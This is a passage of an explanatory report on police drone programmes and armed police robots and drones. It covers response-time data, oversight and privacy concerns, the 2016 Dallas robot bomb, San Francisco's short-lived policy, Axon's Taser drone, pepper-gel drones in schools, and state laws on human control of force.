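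There seems to be enough time for a second approval, even though these programmes exist to save time. On Chula Vista's most urgent calls in 2024, drones took about 3.5 minutes on average to arrive and patrol cars nearly 8, according to GovTech. If a supervisor spent a minute checking each request, the drone would still arrive more than three minutes ahead of the patrol car. The department could also launch at once and have the supervisor confirm the reason during the flight, with the drone turning back if nobody confirmed it. The main drawback is that a second approval requires a second person on duty, and many departments bought drones because they were short of staff.

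The Chula Vista and San Diego policies don't specify who must end a flight or when. The pilot can bring the drone home, and a supervisor could presumably order it back, but neither policy expressly requires them to do so once the reason for the flight no longer applies. Preset limits like those proposed for weapons would help. For example, a pilot could be required to give a reason and get a supervisor's approval before following someone for more than ten minutes.

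State laws add some outside control. At least 18 states require a warrant before police use drones for surveillance or to gather evidence, according to CJTTEC, though its list comes from a 2019 survey and may be out of date. Most of these states make exceptions for emergencies, which would probably include a reported shooting but not a complaint about loud music. California isn't on the list, so its departments' own policies matter more. A state law, AB 481, requires California police to give notice and adopt a policy before they acquire drones, and to report each year on how they use them.

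Beryl Lipton of EFF told Karp that police can use private donations to bypass oversight tied to equipment purchases. San Francisco, for example, accepted $9.4 million from the cryptocurrency company Ripple Labs for the centre that will run its DFR programme. The police department said it had worked closely with the city attorney and had no concerns about the donation.

Courts have settled little so far. Michigan's Supreme Court let a township use drone photographs of a couple's property as evidence in a civil case, but declined to decide whether taking them was an unconstitutional search. In California, a newspaper publisher sued Chula Vista for access to videos from its drone as first responder (DFR) program. The city argued that the videos were investigative records, which are exempt from disclosure. A trial court agreed, but an appeals court overturned its ruling. The publisher's lawyer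 argued persuasively that police who send a drone to find out whether there is anything to investigate cannot call every video part of an investigation.

### What the departments can show

Police departments justify these drones first by pointing to slow response times. CJTTEC reports that the average police response time in New Orleans rose from 51 minutes in 2019 to 146 minutes in 2023, largely because of staff shortages. A drone can reach a call without an officer driving through traffic, and Brookhaven's police estimate that sending one costs about a tenth as much as sending an officer and a car.

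A drone can also prevent officers from making a fatal mistake. In 2019, witnesses in Chula Vista reported a man waving a gun. A drone arrived after about 90 seconds, and the teleoperator saw him use the object to light a cigarette before officers reached him. The drone gave police better evidence and more time to judge it, both of which the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado lacked. One case does not show how often drones prevent such mistakes.

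Published response times depend on which flights a department counts. The table gives four figures for Chula Vista.

| Source | Drones | Officers |
|---|---|---|
| Police, 2018 to May 2026, only when the drone arrived first | 97 seconds | Not given |
| Police, about 2,500 early calls | 148 seconds | Not given |
| GovTech, most urgent calls in 2024 | About 3.5 minutes | Nearly 8 minutes |
| Axios, emergency calls | 4 to 5 minutes | 6 to 9 minutes |

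The second row comes from the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service* (2020) and the last row from Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025). The 97-second average makes the programme look better than it is because it excludes the missions, about 31% of the total, on which the drone did not arrive first. The comparisons with officers are more useful, and the drone is faster in both. Other cities may do less well, since the COPS Office, part of the Justice Department, notes that Chula Vista has little of the snow, rain and fog that keep drones on the ground.

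Chula Vista also reports that drones made a patrol response unnecessary for 4,629 calls, about 19% of its missions. The share was 24% in the early data (589 of about 2,500), and a former officer from Pearland, Texas, gives a similar figure for his old department. All these numbers come from people who ran the programmes, and they do not show how many of the calls would have turned out to need no officer anyway.

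They also do not show how often the decision to send nobody was wrong. A drone over a quiet street cannot see someone lying injured indoors, so a pilot who closes the call may make an error of omission. Departments could count how often someone called again from a cleared address within a day. To test the benefits more fairly, they could also withhold drones from a random selection of less urgent calls and compare the results.

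There is even less evidence on crashes. Cape (2019), which supplied Chula Vista's software, announced that the first 282 flights were "without incident". With so few flights, the true rate could still have been as high as about one incident in 94 flights (the upper end of a 95% confidence range). The Las Vegas police made over 10,000 flights in 2025, so at that rate they would have had more than 100 incidents. The FAA requires agencies to report incidents but not to file regular reports on their flights, which makes a national crash rate hard to calculate. FAA officials have complained that some applicants for waivers reduce the risk to officers by moving it to bystanders.

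### The case against routine flights

EFF objects that drones can film from too far away to be noticed and can see places an officer on foot normally could not, such as back gardens and rooms behind upper windows. It cites leaked footage from San Francisco's police in which drones watched innocent people for minutes without their knowledge. The footage is evidence that such surveillance has happened, but it does not show how common it is.

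EFF also argues that police justify drones by citing armed suspects and serious accidents but often send them to minor calls. Chula Vista's early figures partly support this, since 37% of its flights were for people causing a disturbance and 16% for psychological evaluations. The department would answer that a camera can help officers avoid a confrontation on these calls. That may be true, but sending drones to them also means that a large share of the people police film are in a mental health crisis, and many of them have committed no crime.

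Police can also start using drones for new purposes after buying them. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, Chula Vista police used theirs to broadcast health announcements to homeless encampments, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). Residents of Sonoma County, also in California, allege in a lawsuit that a drone programme meant to find unlicensed cannabis farms went on to photograph swimming pools, hot tubs and a woman's outdoor bath. The county's code inspectors run that programme, not the police, and the county says it takes the allegations seriously. But a police department's drone use could easily expand in the same way if its policy allows any mission the chief considers necessary.

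How police store and share the recordings matters as much as the flight. Flock combines the data from its plate readers in a network that connects more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies, so a car that a drone passes on its way to a noise complaint could turn up in another department's search weeks later. Flock says it keeps the data for 30 days but lets customers choose a different period. New York's police keep drone video for 30 days and Brookhaven's for about 180 unless it is evidence. Minnesota law requires police to delete it within seven days unless it belongs to an active investigation. A short limit protects people even if the pilot made a poor decision, but it leaves them less time to find out and complain.

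Many departments publish their flights online. Chula Vista adds a map and a brief reason after each mission, so residents can find out why a drone flew over their street. The map shows where the drone went, but not where its camera pointed or whom it followed. San Diego's pilots generally don't record at large events unless they see or expect a crime or need to document police contact with someone. This avoids recording bystanders but leaves auditors with no video to check. A log of the camera's direction and zoom, with the pilot's reason for watching anyone for more than a few minutes, would let auditors check how the camera was used without storing more images of people.

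## Armed police robots and drones

Police drones sent to emergency calls can only watch, but a few police forces and companies have armed robots and drones, or planned to. People have operated these machines remotely, and there is no public evidence that police anywhere have used one that decided by itself to use force on a person. The cases differ in who decides to use force, how much that person can see and how far in advance they decide.

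### The legal standard for police force

The law of war generally lets soldiers attack enemy fighters because of who they are, but police have no such permission. Under the Basic Principles that the United Nations adopted in 1990, officers may use firearms against people only in response to serious dangers, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only if less extreme means are insufficient. They may kill intentionally only when it is "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". They must also identify themselves and give a clear warning, unless a warning would be too dangerous or pointless.

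The principles are not a treaty, but Geneva Academy's *Use of Force in Law Enforcement and the Right to Life* notes that states and courts widely regard many of their key rules as binding. The principles refer to firearms, but the same reasoning applies to a robot carrying explosives.

According to a teaching module by UNODC, the UN's office on drugs and crime, an officer who intentionally kills a hostage-taker must honestly believe that the hostage-taker is about to pull the trigger. An officer who approved the shot ten minutes earlier could not have held that belief, because it is about what one person is about to do at the moment of the shot.

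Approval by target type has the same weakness. A machine allowed to fire at anyone carrying a rifle in a certain building might fire at a plain-clothes officer or a student who had picked up the attacker's gun to get it out of reach. Preset limits can still restrict where a police machine goes and when it must stop, but they cannot determine whether a particular person is about to kill someone.

The people who brief the operator share the responsibility. In *McCann and Others v. the United Kingdom*, the European Court of Human Rights considered a 1988 operation in Gibraltar in which British soldiers shot dead three members of the Irish Republican Army because they mistakenly believed the three were about to set off a bomb. The judgment quotes guidance that the individual must decide whether to fire "in the light of the conditions prevailing at the time". The court accepted that the soldiers'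 belief was honest but found a violation of the right to life because of how the authorities had planned and controlled the operation. A remote operator depends even more than those soldiers did on what other people report.

### Dallas

On 7 July 2016, after a protest in Dallas, Texas, an Army reservist named Micah Johnson shot and killed five police officers and wounded nine others and two civilians. He held out on the second floor of a community college while police negotiated with him by telephone for several hours. When the talks failed, police killed him with a bomb carried by a remote-controlled robot, according to DW's *Dallas police defend use of robot-bomb* (2016). No American police department had killed anyone this way before.

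The Las Vegas Review-Journal (2018) reports that the police chief, David Brown, said he made the decision himself because negotiations had failed and he wanted to end the continuing threat. The human in the loop was the department's most senior officer, and he had far more time to decide than any air-defence crew.

That much time makes the killing harder to justify under the UN standard. Johnson was obviously dangerous, but after so many hours he wasn't necessarily an imminent threat when the police detonated the bomb. Killing him may have been unavoidable if he was shooting at people or about to, but if he was cornered with nobody within his reach, the police could perhaps have kept waiting.

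In January 2018 a grand jury declined to charge any of the officers, ending an investigation that had lasted more than 18 months, according to the Dallas Observer. The jurors were deciding whether anyone should face criminal charges, not whether waiting would have worked. The negotiation transcripts could help answer the second question, but KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) reports that the authorities withheld them, along with the ballistic reports. The US Navy published far more about how the crew of the Gettysburg came to fire on two of the Navy's own jets.

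### San Francisco's one-week policy

San Francisco tried to set rules for police robots before an emergency. California's AB 481, which requires police to adopt policies for their drones, also made departments list their other military-style equipment and its uses. The city's police included their several remotely operated robots in a draft policy (Symon, 2022). On 29 November 2022 the Board of Supervisors, the city's legislature, voted 8 to 3 to approve the policy, which allowed police to use the robots for potentially lethal force, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *San Francisco Police Issue Statement Regarding the Use of Remote-Controlled Robots* (2022).

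According to The Robot Report, the text allowed police to kill with a robot only if the lives of officers or the public were at imminent risk. Police also had to have tried other kinds of force or de-escalation, or concluded that these would not subdue the person. Only a few high-ranking officers could authorise the robot's use.

This threshold is close to the UN standard, but its requirements of imminence and senior approval are hard to meet together. If it takes ten minutes to reach and brief a senior officer, either the threat has already lasted ten minutes, which casts doubt on whether it was imminent, or the officer is approving a killing that may become necessary later. The policy could have solved this by requiring a senior officer to permit the robot's use and the operator to confirm, just before using force, that the person was still about to kill someone.

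After a week of protests, San Francisco's supervisors voted unanimously on 6 December to ban lethal robots for the time being and sent the issue back to a committee, according to OPB's *San Francisco supervisors bar police robots from using deadly force for now* (2022). Some supervisors felt that the public had not had enough time to discuss the idea before the first vote. The robots had no autonomy, so the protesters were objecting to lethal police robots even with a person at the controls.

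### Axon's Taser drone

In June 2022, Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, proposed stationing less-lethal drones armed with Tasers in schools and other likely targets of mass shootings. The proposal came shortly after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas.

Axon promised that a human would make every decision to use force. According to the announcement in Government Fleet, this would be an authorised operator who had agreed to take legal and moral responsibility. "Targeting algorithms" would help with the aim, so software would still influence whom the shot hit. *Ethics Team Scuttles Taser Drone* describes an earlier version of the idea, by Axon's chief executive Rick Smith, in which a drone would take off automatically when a microphone with AI detected gunfire.

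Making the operator accept responsibility establishes who answers for a mistake, but the experiment on accountability among airline pilots suggests it may do little to prevent one.

Axon's AI ethics board spent more than a year considering Taser drones for police. A few weeks before the announcement, it voted 8 to 4 against even a pilot study, according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022). The Markup (2023) reports that the board had never considered the drones as an answer to mass shootings.

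Nine members of Axon's AI ethics board resigned on 6 June 2022. In the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), they objected to placing the drones in advance and surrounding them with cameras that stream live video. They thought the plan had no realistic chance of solving mass shootings, and that the surveillance would harm communities that police already watch too closely. The surveillance objection would apply even if the operator never stunned the wrong person, because the cameras would run every day whether or not the Taser was ever fired.

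Axon said it was "pausing" the project, which left room to resume it. Smith later announced partnerships with several drone companies at a Las Vegas conference, according to The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school*. By September 2023 Axon had also bought a maker of military drones.

### Drones inside schools

Campus Guardian Angel, a start-up in Austin, Texas, that some reports call Mithril Defense, has since put a similar idea into practice, with pepper gel instead of a Taser. It keeps small drones in boxes inside school buildings. The drones can flash lights, sound sirens, spray pepper gel or ram an attacker at 60 miles an hour.

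The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026) reports that nine schools were due to have the drones this school year: three in Florida, five in Georgia and one in Colorado. Georgia's number was provisional, and one of the five schools the state first selected had already declined, according to The Current (2026). Roebuck's *Could drones stop a school shooter?* (2026) reports that Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 40 drones, was the first to install them.

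The pilots, some of them professional drone racers, work for the company in Austin, more than 1,000 miles from Florida. A teacher or administrator alerts the pilots with an app or a panic button. The company's co-founder Bill King says in Dawn's *Drones to fight school shooters?* (2026) that AI does not operate the drones. If someone is walking down a corridor with a gun, the pilots first use the drone's radio to try to talk them into putting it down. If the person is already shooting, the pilots go straight to ramming them or using pepper gel.

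Accounts differ on who may authorise that force. The Washington Times (2025) reported in November that only a sworn school district officer could do so. The Colorado Sun (2026) reported in August that the company's command centre made "second-by-second decisions" about flying, spraying and ramming, in close contact with the school and the police. The company may have changed its rules, or an officer may give permission once and leave the rest to the pilots. This matters in Georgia, where a state legislator said the trial would include schools with no police officer on campus. Even where a school has an officer, that officer may be responding to the shooting when the pilots need permission.

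The company aims to respond within 5 seconds, reach the attacker within 15 and stop them within 60, according to NewsNation's *Texas startup using drones to stop active school shooters*. This leaves about 45 seconds between reaching the attacker and stopping them, which is enough to check the target if the pilot uses it. But at 60 miles an hour, a drone crosses a 50-metre corridor in under two seconds. A pilot who spots someone at the far end and rams them at full speed has almost no time to notice that the person is holding a phone rather than a gun. Requiring pilots to hover and check the target before striking would make such mistakes less likely, but it would add a few seconds, during which an attacker can kill more people.

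### False alarms and missing tests

The company relies on officers at the school to recognise a false alarm, and listens to the person who raised the alarm. Its director of tactical operations told The Colorado Sun that frantic screaming is "a high indication" that the alarm is real. But a teacher who mistakes a firework for a gunshot may also scream.

Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real, and that callers sound frantic in 90% of the real cases and 30% of the false ones. Then 9 frantic callers would be reporting a real attack and 297 would be mistaken, so only about 3% of frantic calls would be real. Launching a drone to look would still be reasonable, because its camera can show that a caller was mistaken. But pilots who are already convinced that there is a gunman are more likely to think they see one.

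Curtis Lavarello, who leads a school security consultancy, worries that pilots might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the attacker. The drones may also fail to reach the attacker. Blad (2026), in *Drones to Stop School Shootings*, notes that they cannot fly through closed doors, though they can break some windows, and that schools train pupils and staff to shut themselves in during an attack. Several teachers may also press their buttons at once, making it harder to locate the attacker.

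No school has yet used the drones in a real shooting. Denver7 reported a demonstration in which a trained security guard with a paintball gun could not hit them. Police also joined the company for drills in an empty Texas high school in January 2026, according to The Texas Tribune's *Photos* (2026). These exercises suggest that the drones are fast and hard to shoot down, but they do not show that pilots can pick the right person in a crowd. In Von Quednow's *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting*, the chief executive, Justin Marston, says that work with the FBI and others has gone well but that he wants a broader, peer-reviewed study.

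Florida plans to count violent incidents at the schools, measure response times and ask people whether they feel safer. It will learn little about shootings this way, because they are rare at any one school. Blad reports 13 school shootings with deaths or injuries in the United States between January and late May 2026. If about 30 occur each year across roughly 100,000 public schools, nine schools with average risk would together have one about every 370 years.

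Staged tests could provide better evidence much sooner. Organisers could fill a corridor with running volunteers, some holding phones and one in plain clothes with a police badge and a gun, and raise some alarms when there is no attacker. They could then count how often pilots used force on the wrong person and how often they did not use it on the attacker.

### What the law allows

American law deals more with weapons than with the people who control them. Section 363 of a 2018 federal law bans flying a drone armed with a dangerous weapon without the FAA's authorisation. In February 2026 the Fraternal Order of Police (2026), a police union, asked the agency to authorise trained officers and drones with "de-escalatory capabilities". The FAA regulates airspace rather than the inside of buildings, which is probably why the school drones can operate without waiting for its answer.

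U.S. Congress' *Deescalation Drone Pilot Program Act of 2026* (2026), a Senate bill from April 2026, would go further than the union's request. It would reaffirm the federal ban and create a pilot programme for police drones with non-lethal weapons. According to the Office of Senator Jim Justice (2026), the bill's sponsor wants a streamlined approval process for SWAT teams, the police units that handle armed standoffs.

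Several states ban armed police drones. According to The Verge Today's *Illinois drone weapons facial recognition law*, Maine, Nevada, North Carolina, Oregon, Vermont, Virginia and Wisconsin had done so by 2017, and Florida followed later that year. Florida now pays for drones with pepper gel in its schools, so what the ban covers depends on what counts as armed and perhaps on whether the pilot works for the police. McGowan reports in *New Ohio police drone law stipulates warrant requirements, exceptions* that Ohio banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2026. The Metropolitan Police Department in Washington, DC, rules out both lethal and less-lethal weapons on its drones.

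North Dakota's law began as a bill to ban all weapons on police drones. A 2015 amendment narrowed the ban to lethal weapons, allowing police to use drones armed with Tasers, rubber bullets and pepper spray, according to Route Fifty's *North Dakota* (2015). A 2019 bill to close that gap did not become law. The North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1613* (2025) extended the law to robots and passed with no votes against.

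| Machine | Lethal weapon | Less-lethal weapon |
|---|---|---|
| North Dakota, police drone | Banned | Allowed under remote control |
| North Dakota, police robot | Allowed under remote control, against dangerous objects or an imminent threat to people | Allowed under remote control |
| Ohio, police drone | Banned | Outside the ban |
| Washington, DC, police drone | Banned | Banned |

The North Dakota statute addresses human control more directly than the others. It defines "remotely" as "directly controlled by human action and decisions" and requires that a weapon "cannot be activated autonomously". These statutory requirements are a stronger safeguard than a department's own procedure. Before authorising any force, a department must also adopt a policy that names who may approve it.

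The statute still has gaps. It allows a robot to use lethal force against an imminent and substantial risk of serious injury if an officer in the same position could lawfully do so, but the UN standard for intentional killing requires a threat to life. The statute also defines a robot as a machine that works at least partly without real-time human control. Read literally, this definition might exclude a robot that a person steers throughout, like the one in Dallas, even though such a killing is the obvious case for this kind of law.

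California has no comparable statewide ban. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed one because police sometimes use remotely operated robots to deliver less-lethal force against armed people who have barricaded themselves in, according to Putman.

### What distance does to the decision

Newsom's example illustrates the best argument for these machines. An officer who enters a room with an armed person may have to shoot within a second to survive, while someone operating a robot can let it be shot at and take a second look. The operator is not in danger, so under the UN standard only a threat to somebody else can justify killing. Used this way, a robot should reduce deaths among suspects as well as officers.

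When officers could die storming a building, a commander has a strong motive to keep negotiating. Sending a robot instead removes that motive because it keeps officers out of danger. In Dallas, the robot-delivered bomb spared officers a dangerous assault, but it may also have cut short a wait that could have ended in surrender.

The temptation to use force is probably greater with less-lethal weapons, because a mistake seems easier to forgive. Marston told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his drones would not break up a schoolyard fight, but that they could intervene if a student pulled a knife. That may be a sensible use, but it goes beyond responding to shootings, which is what states are paying for. Police departments could test whether having an armed robot leads to more force by publishing how often they used force in standoffs before and after they acquired one.

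Distance also limits what the operator perceives. The school pilots wear goggles that show the view from a drone's camera, while colleagues watch the school's other cameras and relay what they see. An officer in the corridor could hear a shot behind them or notice that everyone was running from a different room. Colleagues' reports may make up for some of what the pilot misses, but they also expose the pilot to other people's mistakes, as happened with the soldiers in Gibraltar.

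### Where software already comes in

Software comes closest to police use of force when it raises the alarm. Von Quednow describes an AI system in Nashville that failed to detect a student's gun in January 2025 before he killed a 16-year-old girl. Another, in Baltimore County, Maryland, flagged an empty bag of crisps as a possible firearm later that year. Neither system controlled a weapon. If a school linked such a detector to armed drones, the drones might launch without a human decision, although a pilot would still decide whether to use force.

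A 15-second target makes that link attractive, because a teacher needs part of those 15 seconds to find the button. Automatic aiming could come next, as Axon planned. North Dakota's statute would not clearly forbid either step as long as a person activated the weapon. The Geneva talks concern weapons of war, so they are unlikely to produce rules for police. To keep the judgement with a person, a state could require the operator to view the target live and confirm the threat immediately before each use of force.
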